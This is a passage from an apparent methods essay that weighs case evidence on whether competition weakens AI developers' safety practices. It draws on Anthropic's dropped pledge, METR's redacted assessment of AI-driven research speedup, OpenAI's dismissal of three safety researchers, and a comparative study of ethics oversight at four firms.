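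Internal documents could separate the explanations much better than public statements do.

| Document | Expected if competition was the reason | Expected if the rule was unworkable |
|---|---|---|
| Dated drafts of the new policy | Work speeds up after rivals' releases | Work speeds up after inconclusive safety tests |
| Cost estimates for the next level of safeguards | Feasible, but slow enough for rivals to overtake | Not feasible even after a long delay |
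| Board papers on the alternatives | Directors would keep the pledge if rivals matched it | Directors would drop it whatever rivals did |

Board papers of the first kind would be nearly conclusive evidence for the competition explanation. The best evidence for the critics' account would be messages from 2023 or 2024 in which executives treated the pledge as something to revise once it became burdensome. Outsiders have none of these documents.

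### METR inside Anthropic

In 2026 METR, an outside evaluator, read a lot of Anthropic's internal material, though to study a different question. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

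METR studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own index of capabilities had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

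This kind of access can reveal what a company's publications leave out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research a lot, but less than twofold. In the private version, its central estimate was just below twofold, and it said a speedup above twofold was plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with the company's central estimate, but readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to twofold.

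Anthropic's policy has a threshold for models that could compress two years of earlier AI progress into one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers have to take much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

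Readers who can't see the redacted evidence can't judge how much likelier it is under one explanation than another, so they can only decide how far to trust METR. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in September that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgment, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. An accountant who signs off a company's books without publishing them is at least applying known rules. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Both points are reasonable, but Anthropic's doesn't make the redacted evidence any easier to check.

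METR's independence also has limits. Anthropic gave it free use of its models but didn't otherwise pay for the work. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that criticising the redactions could affect its access to companies in future.

The original plan for METR's assessment of Anthropic included a check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. For research on safety behaviour, this is the most disappointing gap, because safety compute is one of the few direct measures of what a developer does. The assessment is a good model of how to gain access to a company, but it provides little evidence on whether competition makes Anthropic less careful.

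### Conflicting accounts at OpenAI

The people involved in a case sometimes disagree about what happened. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). According to OpenAI, an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

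The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

When a company is accused of punishing researchers for raising safety concerns, and it says they broke a rule, both sides' denials are weak evidence. The company would deny retaliating whether or not it had, and the researchers would deny breaking the rule whether or not they had. The likelihood ratio for each denial is close to 1, so someone who thought retaliation was 50% likely before hearing the denials should still put it near 50%.

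Korbak's remark is more useful because it is specific and may be compatible with OpenAI's account. Communicating with an outside evaluator can involve sensitive information, so both sides might agree about what the researchers did but disagree about whether it was allowed. That would be easier to investigate than the company's motives. An outsider would want to see the written policy, any agreement between OpenAI and METR about what staff could share, and the messages themselves. It would also help to know how OpenAI had treated other employees. Its account would be much more credible if it had dismissed people for similar breaches unrelated to safety, while the researchers' account would be much more credible if others had shared comparable information and kept their jobs.

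The dismissals could affect safety even if OpenAI's account is right. Safety staff who have watched three colleagues lose their jobs may share less with evaluators, including things they are allowed to share. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how often OpenAI's staff contacted evaluators before and after October, without settling why the company fired anyone. Neither account establishes that competition played a part in the dismissals.

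### Four companies chosen for their controversies

A comparison of several cases should be more convincing than a single case, provided the researcher doesn't choose them because of how they turned out. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Frimpong uses "ethics suppression" to mean that a company has formal ethical oversight with little practical influence on its decisions. This differs from *ethics washing*, where a company adopts ethical language mainly for appearances, because a company can be sincere about its ethics board and still ignore it when a launch date approaches.

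Frimpong read company policies, public statements, journalism and academic work, and coded them by hand on five dimensions:

- the ethics structures that each company had;
- whether those structures had authority over decisions;
- how much competitive pressure the company was under;
- whether staff could escalate a concern or delay a release;
- whether ethical influence survived.

All four companies had visible principles and review processes, and none openly rejected ethics. Frimpong found that these principles and processes were mostly advisory, and that competition left less time for review and weakened the influence of oversight.

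Frimpong's choice of cases undermines the conclusion about competition. To be included, a company had to be under substantial competitive pressure and have documented controversies, internal dissent or ethical disputes. Frimpong would therefore have found companies with both pressure and conflict even if the two were unrelated, so the likelihood ratio is again about 1. Testing whether competition matters would require companies or periods with less pressure, and companies under pressure whose oversight held up.

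Some of the timing also fails a simple hoop test, that a cause must come before its effect. Frimpong places the problem in the race to commercialise generative AI, but the main evidence on Google is the departure of the ethics researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Google already had rivals in language models by then, so competition could still have contributed. Part of the evidence on Meta concerns content moderation problems, which Frimpong notes are older than generative AI.

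Frimpong found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft than at the other three companies. This could have counted against the theory, but Frimpong treats Microsoft as an example of how even mature governance remains exposed to pressure. If both visible conflict and a lack of it support the theory, it is hard to see what evidence from a company could count against it.

Frimpong also acknowledges that one person did all the coding and that the study used only public sources and included no interviews. The study aims to develop a concept rather than to estimate how common ethics suppression is. It is useful as a list of things to look for. Researchers could count how often a safety team delayed a launch, and check whether it could veto one and whether reviews got shorter when a rival was about to release a model. They should choose the launches before they know which ones led to a dispute.

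### Objections to case evidence

The other episodes in this section have the same selection problem. People study Anthropic's policy change and OpenAI's dismissals because they made the news, and a safety team that quietly delays a model for three weeks doesn't. In a contrary case, Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. They did so while competing hard with each other. Someone who collected only cases like this could write an equally one-sided study concluding that competition never does harm.

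Companies also choose what to disclose. A researcher can partly correct for this by giving more weight to statements that a company had reasons to avoid. Anthropic's admission that it can't meet some of its own requirements alone is more informative than its praise for its own safeguards. But a company that admits something embarrassing may still have left out something worse, as the two versions of the August report illustrate.

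Hindsight is harder to guard against. In 2024, the escape clause could just as well have looked like a sensible precaution that Anthropic would never use, but it looks like an early warning now that the company has dropped the pledge. Keeping a record of what people concluded before the outcome was known helps. METR (2026) did this in its review of an earlier Anthropic report, from February, on the risk that models would automate research. METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had only the report's evidence, which included a staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. The review therefore shows that Anthropic was right about the risk but had not made a good argument for it at the time.

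Generalising from one developer to another is risky for the reasons that apply to ordinary firms, and also because developers may copy one another. GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they do, a researcher will find several developers that dropped a pledge under competitive pressure, but these cases will not be independent evidence because the later ones will partly be copies of the first.

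A case study's findings can also go out of date within months. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between early April and late May 2026, and another followed in July. The February version was superseded before a journal could have published a study of it. The incentives behind a decision may last longer than the policy's wording. A developer has a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed a threshold under any version that imposes heavy burdens for crossing one.

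### Checking cases against cross-firm studies

Cross-firm studies can supply the starting probabilities for process tracing, but strong case evidence makes it less important to settle which industry an AI company most resembles. A reader persuaded by evidence that airlines and factories became less safe when money was short might start with a 60% probability that competition explains Anthropic's decision. Another, who thinks the improvement at nuclear plants in competitive markets is more relevant, might start at 30%. If the case evidence is four times as likely when that explanation is true as when it is false, they end up at 86% and 63%. If it is only 1.33 times as likely, they end up at 67% and 36%, and still disagree about whether the explanation is more likely than not.

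Case studies can help show whether the result from nuclear plants applies to a frontier developer. Hausman attributes the plants' safety record to the fact that a reactor earns nothing when it has to shut down. An investigator inside a developer could look for the same mechanism in the records of past launches. The nuclear result would be more relevant if executives delayed a model because they feared that customers would leave after an accident, and less relevant if they rushed one out because a rival was a week from launching. A handful of launches could show which of these pressures influenced the decisions, but not how large either effect was.

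A cross-firm study can also test an explanation drawn from a single case. Suppose someone concludes that Anthropic dropped its pledge because it was preparing to go public. If such preparation generally has this effect, other companies should also become less careful in the year or two before they go public. Economists could check this with official injury records from hundreds of factories whose owners went public. If injuries didn't rise, the explanation for Anthropic would have to depend on something specific to AI or to that company.

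Researchers could test the explanation on a second developer, OpenAI, which was reportedly aiming to list in 2027. They could write down now what they expect to happen to its safety tests, published commitments and release dates before the sale, and what they would expect if the listing made no difference. That way, they would make their prediction before knowing the outcome, and would avoid choosing a company because something had already gone wrong with its listing.
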